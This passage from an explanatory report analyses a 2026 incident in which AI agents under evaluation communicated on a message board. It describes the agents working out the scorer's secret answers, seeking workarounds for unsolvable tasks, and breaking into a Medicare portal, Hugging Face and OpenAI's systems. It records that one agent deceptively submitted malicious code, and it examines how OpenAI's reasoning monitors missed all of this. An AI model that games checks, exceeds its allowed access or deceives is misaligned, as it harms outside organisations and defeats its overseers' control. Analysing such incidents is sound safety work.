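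The agents' behavior gives METR's reading some extra support. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret string of characters. Within hours of opening the board, the agents worked out how to calculate that string for any task. If they had wanted only the right answer, they could have submitted it. They held back because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained the wrong way, though OpenAI ran no such check.

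In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), but OpenAI found that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the agents' reasoning, and it strongly suggests that agents looked for a way around tasks they couldn't do.

Written reasoning can leave out what decided an action, so counting stated reasons doesn't show how often each one was the cause. In this case, though, the agents were remarkably open about cheating, and METR found no sign that they had disguised their reasoning to fool the scorer. A bigger worry is that most of the analysis was done by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators had to rely on it because the transcripts were so long, often millions of tokens each, and the analysis used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's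 computing credits.

The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

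### How long it took to notice

OpenAI could explain a lot by the end of August, but it had been slow to notice that there was anything to explain.

| Event in 2026 | When it happened | When OpenAI found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents post their first message to one another | 12 May | Around 26 May | About 2 weeks |
| Agents gain access to an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 6 to 11 weeks |
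| Agents take control of a shared software store at OpenAI | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days |
| Agents first extract data from Hugging Face's internal systems | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Agents spread through OpenAI's research systems | 19 July | 19 July | Same day |

Hugging Face was the first to discover the intrusion into its systems, and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. The two companies had to compare records before they realised they were investigating the same event.

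The delay was longer in the case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and at least ten days after learning of it. The dates don't show whether OpenAI lacked a record of the access or had one that nobody had read. OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs after the Hugging Face incident, so it may have found an old record that way.

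For Hugging Face, the evidence is clearer. Some activity was never recorded or was lost, for example in resets. Those gaps made reconstruction harder, but they don't explain the delay. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing in reasoning that OpenAI stored, and left messages on a system that OpenAI ran, but nobody was reading enough of it. OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning but had concentrated on agents that its staff used for programming, not on training and testing.

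OpenAI staff read some of the evidence in time but didn't grasp how serious it was. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the board again, and they advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, other staff discovered that agents had taken control of the software store. They repaired it, but the managers responsible for such incidents didn't know about the board or what it meant, and the tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Better recording wouldn't have helped much with the 27 June alert, because the staff who handled it had already found the board.

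Even with the same-day discovery on 19 July, staff did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In that time, the agents gained control of more of OpenAI's machines.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of reasoning to training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. It expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI claims the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.
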